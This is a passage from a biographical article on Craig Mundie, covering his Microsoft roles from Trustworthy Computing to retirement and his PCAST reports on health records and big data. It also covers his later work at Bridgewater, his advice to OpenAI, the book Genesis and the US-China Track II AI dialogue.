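Gates made the programme compulsory on 15 January 2002, when he told all employees by memo that security now came before new features. Directions on Microsoft (2002) counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top and covered every product group. Mundie's staff had been working to define Trustworthy Computing, but they could not have ordered the Windows developers to stop work. Coffee and Fisher (2002) wrote in *Trusting in Microsoft* that Mundie would have to answer to Gates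 if the company failed to follow through.

Microsoft's first practical step was to stop writing new code. Some 7,000 programmers were to spend February 2002 in security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites The New York Times. In *Trustworthy Computing From Fingertips to Eyeballs*, Neowin reported that Mundie described the next phase as changing products already in development. Microsoft left the web server out of the default installation of most editions of Windows Server 2003 to give attackers fewer ways in. In 2004 it turned on the Windows XP firewall by default and required security checks throughout the development of its main products.

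In the third phase, Mundie wanted to build a "chain of trust" into the products, in which each part of a computer, starting with the hardware, checks the next before letting it run. Microsoft scaled this plan back heavily, and the main part to reach customers was BitLocker, a disk-encryption feature in Windows Vista.

The programme improved Microsoft's methods faster than it improved its customers' safety. The Blaster worm infected Windows computers around the world in August 2003. Six years after Gates's memo, Scott Charney, then head of Trustworthy Computing, conceded that the company's first two major security initiatives had fallen short of their goals, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft's 'trust' chief steers his company back toward Trusted model*. Microsoft broke up the central group in 2014. *Looking Forward Trustworthy Computing* (2014), Microsoft's own assessment, presents the programme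 as adopted by then in every part of the company, though the compulsory checks did outlast the group.

### Dividing Gates's job

On 15 June 2006, Microsoft (2006) announced that Gates would give up daily work in July 2008. Ray Ozzie, the creator of the collaboration program Lotus Notes, became chief software architect at once, and Mundie "immediately" took the new title of chief research and strategy officer. The Institute for Systems Biology biography is therefore wrong to date his appointment to 2007. Mundie took over Gates's duties in stages during the two-year transition.

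According to The New York Times' *Gates Plans His Leave Amid Great Change* (2007), Mundie dealt with governments and the public, planned for the long term and looked after software close to the hardware, such as Windows, while Ozzie worked inside the company on nearer-term products and internet software. Their roles overlapped somewhat in practice. Microsoft had assigned Gates's responsibility for incubations (small internal projects to develop new products) to Mundie, but Ozzie told eWeek, in *Is Microsoft Ready for Gates Transition*, that his own responsibilities started with "incubations and advanced development".

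Mundie oversaw Microsoft Research, while Rashid continued to run the laboratories day to day. He also directed incubations and new businesses in health and education, and worked with Smith on intellectual property and technology policy. He planned three to ten years ahead, according to the introduction to *New Software Industry Conference* (Mundie, 2007).

Mundie and Ozzie had company-wide responsibilities but no direct control of any product group, as The Seattle Times noted in *Microsoft's new leaders prepare for the post-Gates era* (2007). This mattered less while they reported to Gates, because product groups took what he said very seriously. Directions on Microsoft's *Gates Stepping Down* (2006) warned that Gates would be hard to replace as the final judge of technical disputes between divisions.

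During the transition, both men began reporting to Ballmer, the chief executive. Ballmer controlled every division but lacked Gates's technical authority, so Mundie probably had to do more of the persuading himself. Ozzie's departure, announced in 2010, suggests that the arrangement did not work well. Microsoft did not appoint another chief software architect.

### From incubation to product

One of Mundie's incubation projects addressed the problem he had worked on at Alliant, how to use several processors at once. By the mid-2000s Intel and AMD were putting more than one processor core on each chip, and ordinary programs could not use the extra cores. George Chrysanthakopoulos, an engineer in Mundie's group, developed the Concurrency and Coordination Runtime, a software library for writing programs that could.

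Alliant's compiler divided loops automatically, but with the new library the programmer splits a program into small tasks that communicate by sending messages to queues, called ports. When a message arrives, the library runs the task attached to that port on any free processor. It can also delay a task until messages have arrived at two ports. A robot, for example, can respond to its bumper while still analysing a camera image, and can wait for readings from both wheels before working out its position.

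Microsoft included the library in Robotics Studio, a kit for programming robots that it released in December 2006. Many researchers chose ROS, an open-source rival, and the kit did not become the industry standard. Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014. Some of the library's ideas survived in TPL Dataflow, a later tool for .NET programmers.

The health business was a larger commitment. In 2006 Microsoft bought a Washington hospital's system for combining patients' records from separate databases, and sold it to other hospitals as Amalga. In 2007 it launched HealthVault, a free online service where people could store their own medical records. Microsoft moved Amalga into a joint venture with General Electric in 2012, sold its share to General Electric in 2016, and closed HealthVault in 2019. Few patients wanted to assemble their own records, and Google had given up on a service similar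 to HealthVault in 2012, which suggests that HealthVault failed as much because of the idea as because of Microsoft's execution.

In The New York Times in February 2010, Dick Brass, a former Microsoft vice-president, argued that the company routinely frustrated its own inventors despite its excellent laboratories. His team had invented ClearType, which makes text sharper on screens, but rival groups inside Microsoft disparaged it, and he wrote that a fully working version took a decade to reach Windows. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, replied the same day that ClearType was now on about a billion PCs, and that a company of Microsoft's size should judge an innovation by how many people it reached.

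Shaw's reply did not settle the complaint about delay. Microsoft announced ClearType in 1998 and included it in Windows XP in 2001, but did not turn it on by default until Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007. Research sometimes reached customers faster. Kinect, a sensor that let people control games by moving their bodies, used software from Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory and sold eight million units in its first two months in 2010. GeekWire lists it among the projects Mundie championed. Mundie could support an invention, but he could not make another division adopt it because he had no product group of his own.

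### Leaving Microsoft, 2012 to 2014

Ballmer told staff on 14 December 2012 that Mundie would become his senior adviser and retire in 2014, WRAL TechWire reported. Eric Rudder, the chief technical strategy officer, took over research, privacy and security, and technology policy. In July 2013 Ballmer removed Mundie from the senior leadership team so that he could spend the rest of the year on a special project. Mundie was then to spend 2014 as a consultant. Ballmer did not describe the project in the memo that bit-tech quoted in *Ballmer details Microsoft re-org plan*. Rashid stopped running Microsoft Research in the same reorganisation. Harry Shum took over Rudder's new duties after a year, as Ballmer announced in *New Roles for Eric Rudder and Harry Shum* (2013). Mundie retired at the end of 2014, after 22 years with the company.

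## Presidential advisory councils and advisory work after Microsoft

### Appointments by Clinton and Obama

Mundie advised the US government for most of the years he handled Microsoft's technology policy. President Bill Clinton announced in August 2000 that he would appoint Mundie to the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), and President Barack Obama named him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) on 27 April 2009.

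The president appoints up to 30 industry executives to NSTAC. President Ronald Reagan created it in 1982, when the coming break-up of AT&T meant that the government could no longer rely on one telephone company in an emergency. It gives the president technical information and advice on national security telecommunications policy, according to the White House announcement of Mundie's appointment. Mundie was then in charge of Microsoft's consumer strategy, an odd background for the post, but his work moved closer to the committee's after 2001, when he took up computer security. According to a biography on the website of Planet Word, a language museum in Washington on whose board he sits, he served for ten years, which puts his departure in about 2010.

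PCAST covers all of science and technology, and the president chooses its members too. Obama's first council had 20, mostly from universities. They included three Nobel laureates and Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, according to the White House's *President Obama Announces Members of Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2009). In that announcement, the White House said the council would help "formulate policy", which overstates its power. Neither PCAST nor NSTAC can spend public money on a programme, issue a rule or force an agency to act, and the president can ignore their advice. PCAST also depends on each president to renew it. Zeitzer's *White House Announces New Members of President’s Council on Science and Technology* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump re-established it in January 2025 and named new members in March 2026.

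Mundie worked for Microsoft throughout his time on NSTAC and for more than five and a half of his nearly eight years on PCAST. Federal ethics rules treat the two roles differently. NSTAC members represent their industry, so the government expects them to have commercial interests. Outside members of a council like PCAST normally count as special government employees, part-time officials who disclose their finances to ethics officers and stay out of contracts and other matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's. An exemption lets them advise on general rules that affect their employer only as one company among many, although shares they own may require a separate waiver.

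### The 2010 report on health records

Mundie's largest role on PCAST was co-chairing, with the physician Christine Cassel, the working group that drafted *Realizing the Full Potential of Health Information Technology* (2010), a report about medical records. The group met in December 2009 and January 2010, and the full council approved the report, with some changes, that July.

Almost 80% of American doctors then lacked even rudimentary digital records. Congress had authorised at least $20 billion in 2009 to encourage them to buy record systems, with extra payments for those who made "meaningful use" of them. But the systems stored data in proprietary formats that others could not read. The working group worried that the subsidies would spread this problem by leading thousands of hospitals and practices to install incompatible software.

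PCAST recommended a "universal exchange language" for health data. A system would break a record into the smallest pieces that made sense on their own, such as one test result, instead of sending it whole. Each piece would carry a tag describing what it was, where it came from and what privacy protection it needed. Separate index services would track where the pieces were, much as a search engine indexes web pages, while the data stayed with the hospitals that had collected it.

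Under PCAST's plan, if a patient had a blood test in Seattle and later fell ill in Boston, the Boston doctor could find the result with one query. The Seattle hospital would keep the result, with a tag identifying the patient, the laboratory, the date and the people whom the patient allows to see it. Index services would check the doctor's authority, pass the query among themselves and locate the result along with any of the patient's records at other hospitals. The tag would also have to preserve the context of each piece of data, because "penicillin" could be a drug prescribed to the patient or one the patient is allergic to. PCAST wanted to do this without a national patient number, so the search would have to match names, birth dates and similar details, which can lead to one patient being mistaken for another.

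PCAST urged the federal health IT office to announce at once that systems would need this ability by 2013 to qualify for the payments, according to the extract the National Academies reprinted. David Blumenthal, who ran the office, said Obama strongly supported the approach, according to *PCAST Report* (2010), a December blog post. The office then asked for public comments, and AMIA (2011), the professional association for medical informatics, was among those that replied in January.

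The government did not meet PCAST's timetable. The next set of payment rules, published in 2012, took effect in 2014 and relied mainly on summary documents that one provider sends to another. The network of index services never appeared in the form PCAST described. Exchange in small pieces came later through FHIR, a standard that lets a program request a single item such as a prescription. Federal rules issued in 2020 required certified record systems to support FHIR by the end of 2022. PCAST had identified the right problem and roughly the right unit of exchange, but its timetable was about a decade too optimistic.

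Mundie had a commercial interest in the subject. When Microsoft (2009) announced his appointment to the council, it listed its health business among those he oversaw. Its two record systems, Amalga and HealthVault, would have been more useful if every hospital had exported its data in a common format. But the recommendation would have helped Microsoft's competitors just as much, and the companies with the most to lose were the established vendors whose formats kept customers from leaving. The report discloses Mundie's affiliation by giving his Microsoft title beside his name.

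### The 2014 report on big data and privacy

In a speech on 17 January 2014, Obama asked for a review of what large collections of data meant for privacy. PCAST supplied a technical report that May. Susan Graham and William Press, both computer scientists, co-chaired the working group, and Mundie was a member. PCAST listed him as senior adviser to Microsoft's chief executive.

American privacy practice relied heavily on asking people for consent when a company collected their data and on removing names before anyone shared it. The working group thought both safeguards were failing. According to the White House (2014) summary, methods for identifying people in data often outpaced methods for hiding their identities, and it was increasingly hard to tell when data was collected whether it would prove sensitive. For example, someone could combine a harmless-looking list of supermarket purchases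 with other data and infer that a customer is pregnant.

The main recommendation was therefore to regulate how organisations use data more than what they collect, according to the Computing Community Consortium, which Graham chaired. Mundie had argued for the same change in Foreign Affairs two months earlier. He proposed enforcing it by wrapping personal data in tags that stated the permitted uses and making programs obtain approval before opening it. These tags closely resemble those in the health report. A rule about use is hard to police, since outsiders can see that a company holds data more easily than they can see what it does with it.

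A focus on use also suited companies that already held a great deal of data, including Microsoft and Google, whose chairman, Schmidt, was also in the working group. Another recommendation in the White House summary, that the government should set an example by buying privacy-preserving cloud services, suited Microsoft too, since it sold cloud services. These interests are a reason to look for support from people with less at stake, although they don't make the advice wrong, and the two co-chairs were academics.

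The Commerce Department followed up by asking for comments on how the administration's proposed privacy bill should deal with big data. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2014), a civil liberties group, answered in August. The White House published a draft of the bill in February 2015, but Congress did not pass it.

### Mundie & Associates and Bridgewater

After leaving Microsoft, Mundie set up Mundie & Associates, a consultancy that advises chief executives on technology strategy, cybersecurity, research management and technology's effects on geopolitics. An older Institute for Systems Biology biography describes his work with the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University on an "all-digital" medical school.

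Mundie's most senior job in this period was at Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund. Its founder, Ray Dalio, asked Gates for a recommendation, and Gates suggested Mundie, according to *Billionaire Ray Dalio's firing of a future Fortune 500 CEO revealed* (Copeland, 2023), an extract from Copeland's critical book about the firm. Copeland gives Mundie's title as vice-chairman, while Mundie's own biographies, including the one at the GoldLab Foundation, list him as co-executive chairman from 2015 to 2016. He may have held both titles in turn.

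Copeland writes that Mundie soon proposed several consultants. One was Keith Alexander, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, whom Dalio put in charge of security at about $4 million a year. Mundie also joined the advisory board of IronNet, Alexander's cybersecurity company, though it isn't clear which came first.

It is unclear why Mundie left. Senior outsiders tended not to last at Bridgewater. In late 2015 Dalio fired Larry Culp, a newly hired adviser who later ran General Electric, for telling him that the firm had too many people with vague responsibilities. Mundie may have left on better terms, since the GoldLab Foundation lists him as an adviser to Bridgewater afterwards. His biography on the White House's *PCAST Members* pages omits Bridgewater, although he was on the council while he worked there, but it may have been written before he took the job.

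### His role at OpenAI

There is reasonably good evidence that Mundie advised OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, but little evidence of what he did. An undated biography for COSM, a technology conference, lists OpenAI among the organisations he advises. The photograph on the page dates from 2019, which suggests an early connection, but the organisers could have updated the text later. *Genesis* (2024), a November 2024 notice for a public talk from the museum Planet Word, called him an "advisor to OpenAI". He sits on the museum's board, so this description probably came from him.

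In about 2023, the business magazine Worth reported that Mundie had "played a role facilitating agreement" between Microsoft and OpenAI, and that he had access to the most advanced versions of OpenAI's models as a result. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and had announced much larger investments by January 2023. Worth does not specify which agreement he helped with, or how. The claim is plausible because he was advising Microsoft and knew its leaders well, but the article was based on an interview with him, so the claim may rest on his own account.

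Two other accounts are consistent with this but don't confirm it. In March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, Mundie demonstrated the model to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, whose column also ran in The Irish Times as *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later interviewed Mundie on stage in the Commonwealth Club's *Craig Mundie with Sam Altman*. These accounts show that Mundie followed OpenAI's work closely and that Altman was willing to appear with him, but not when he began advising the company, whether it paid him, or whether he still advises it.

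### *Genesis* and Mundie's public influence

Mundie wrote *Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* with Schmidt and Henry Kissinger, who died a year before it came out in November 2024. The book is about what happens to people and governments when machines take over some of the work of understanding and acting in the world. According to the Commonwealth Club's summary, its main claim is that AI could help with problems as large as climate change and war but could also displace human judgement, so people should avoid both blind faith and unjustified fear. Mundie leans towards hope. He told Worth that human biology will always be too complicated for humans, but that AI could model it fully and move medicine from cure to prevention. In support, Worth cites AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Predicting a protein's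 shape, though a great achievement, is a far smaller problem than modelling the behaviour of a whole body.

Many more people have probably encountered Mundie's views through Friedman than through the book. In the 2023 column, Mundie called AI "mankind's greatest invention to date", a remark the Deccan Herald also carried. Friedman describes Mundie as his technology tutor, which a security blogger objected to in 2026 after Friedman wrote about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model skilled at finding security flaws. The blogger's post, flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, complained that Mundie was the column's only technical source and that his products at Microsoft had all failed. The claim about his products is too sweeping, since the blogger's list of failures includes Windows CE, which Microsoft sold for many years. The complaint about sourcing is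 fair, because a columnist who learns a subject from one person has trouble telling when that person is wrong.

### The Track II dialogue with China

Mundie also co-chairs the American side of a Track II dialogue on AI with China. In Track II talks, private citizens meet outside official diplomacy, so they can test ideas without committing their governments. The Chinese host is the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which has close ties to the foreign ministry. Its president, Wang Chao, leads the Chinese side.

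At a forum in Shanghai in July 2025, Mundie recalled that the informal talks began soon after Kissinger first met Chinese leaders, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). He presumably meant Kissinger's visit to Beijing in July 2023, at age 100, rather than Kissinger's first trip in 1971. The second meeting took place by video on 7 August 2024, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024). Mundie's co-chair was Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

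The third meeting, again by video, took place on 28 February 2025 and covered current risks in AI governance. The Chinese delegation included the former ambassador to Washington Cui Tiankai, several AI researchers and a senior vice-president of the internet company Baidu. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025) names no Americans except the co-chairs and reports no agreement beyond a willingness to keep talking. Both American co-chairs had ties to OpenAI, a leading AI developer. Summers sat on its board at the time of both meetings, and Mundie was advising the company.

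A separate dialogue between Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began in October 2019 and had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to the Brookings Institution (2025). Its participants have published a shared glossary of AI terms so that the two sides can tell when they mean the same thing. Mundie's group appears to have published nothing comparable. It may have passed ideas to officials in private, which is a normal purpose of Track II talks, but outsiders cannot check that.

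In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a way to communicate about incidents, as reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Mundie and many others had been calling for such cooperation, but no public evidence links the agreement to his talks.

In January 2026, Mundie and Friedman presented a framework at Stanford University for establishing trust in AI systems. The framework grew out of conversations with leaders in the United States, Europe and China and is now part of a Stanford research initiative, according to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026).

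### Current positions and financial interests

Mundie's biographies differ about his posts, mainly because organisations leave old versions online. The most useful recent one comes from the publisher of *Genesis*. Some of the companies in the older versions have changed so much that his roles there have probably ended. Chad Mirkin, another PCAST member, co-founded the biotechnology company Aurasense Therapeutics, which was later renamed Exicure. IronNet filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and SomaLogic, which measured proteins in blood, merged with another company in January 2024.

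| Organisation | Mundie's role | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Adviser on quantum computing and cybersecurity | Current |
| Institute for Systems Biology | Director | Current |
| Cleveland Clinic | Technology adviser | Current |
| Young companies in AI, biotechnology, fusion energy and materials | Investor and adviser | Current, but the publisher does not name them |
| China-US Track II dialogue | American co-chair | Current |
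| OpenAI | Adviser | Uncertain; Planet Word listed it in November 2024 |
| Bridgewater | Co-executive chairman, then adviser | Chairmanship ended in 2016; advisory role probably over |
| Exicure, IronNet and SomaLogic | Adviser | Probably over |

These posts give him a financial interest in much of what he discusses in public. He invests in AI and biotechnology companies, and he argues that people underrate what AI will do for medicine. He also told Worth that he applauded OpenAI's decision to release its models early and learn from their use before settling on a long-term strategy. Worth disclosed his connection to OpenAI in the same article but did not mention his investments.
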